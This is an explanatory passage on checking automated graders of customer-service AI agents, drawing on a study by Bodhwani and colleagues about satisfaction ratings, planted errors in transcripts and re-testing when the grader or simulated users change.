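The human ratings used to check a grader also have to measure the right thing. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. Two machine graders' scores correlated strongly with their satisfaction ratings (0.85 and 0.83). However, 57.5% of the conversations that people found satisfying had failed, close to the 57.3% failure rate for all 150. Only 40 conversations counted as satisfying, so the 57.5% is imprecise, but there is no sign that satisfaction predicted success. A company could therefore find that a grader agrees closely with these ratings and still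 not know how many customers got what they needed.

A grader that could see the task and the agent's actions did better in a larger set of conversations. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in the set. Human readers need the same evidence. For example, they need a bank's current list of fees to judge whether its chatbot quoted the right fee.

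Real errors may be too rare for a random sample to contain many. Testers can add errors by changing one detail, such as a fee, in good transcripts and mixing these with unaltered ones before grading. If the grader misses 10 of 50 altered transcripts, it misses about 20% of errors of that kind, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. People only have to confirm that each change creates an error. The estimated miss rate will probably be too low if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones.

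Planted faults should therefore include subtle ones. The main grader in the study by Bodhwani and colleagues perfectly separated badly weakened versions of an agent from working ones. But when two agents' success rates were less than ten percentage points apart, it rated the worse agent higher 31% of the time. A bank that plants only absurd fees, such as $5,000 for a replacement card, won't learn whether its grader can detect a fee that is wrong by two dollars.

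Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating such checks whenever the grader, the simulated user or the range of agents changes, rather than on fixed dates. A bank that replaces the model playing its customers should at least reread a sample of conversations and repeat its tests with planted faults. It may also need new labels for the grader, because the grader can make different mistakes when the simulated customers write differently.
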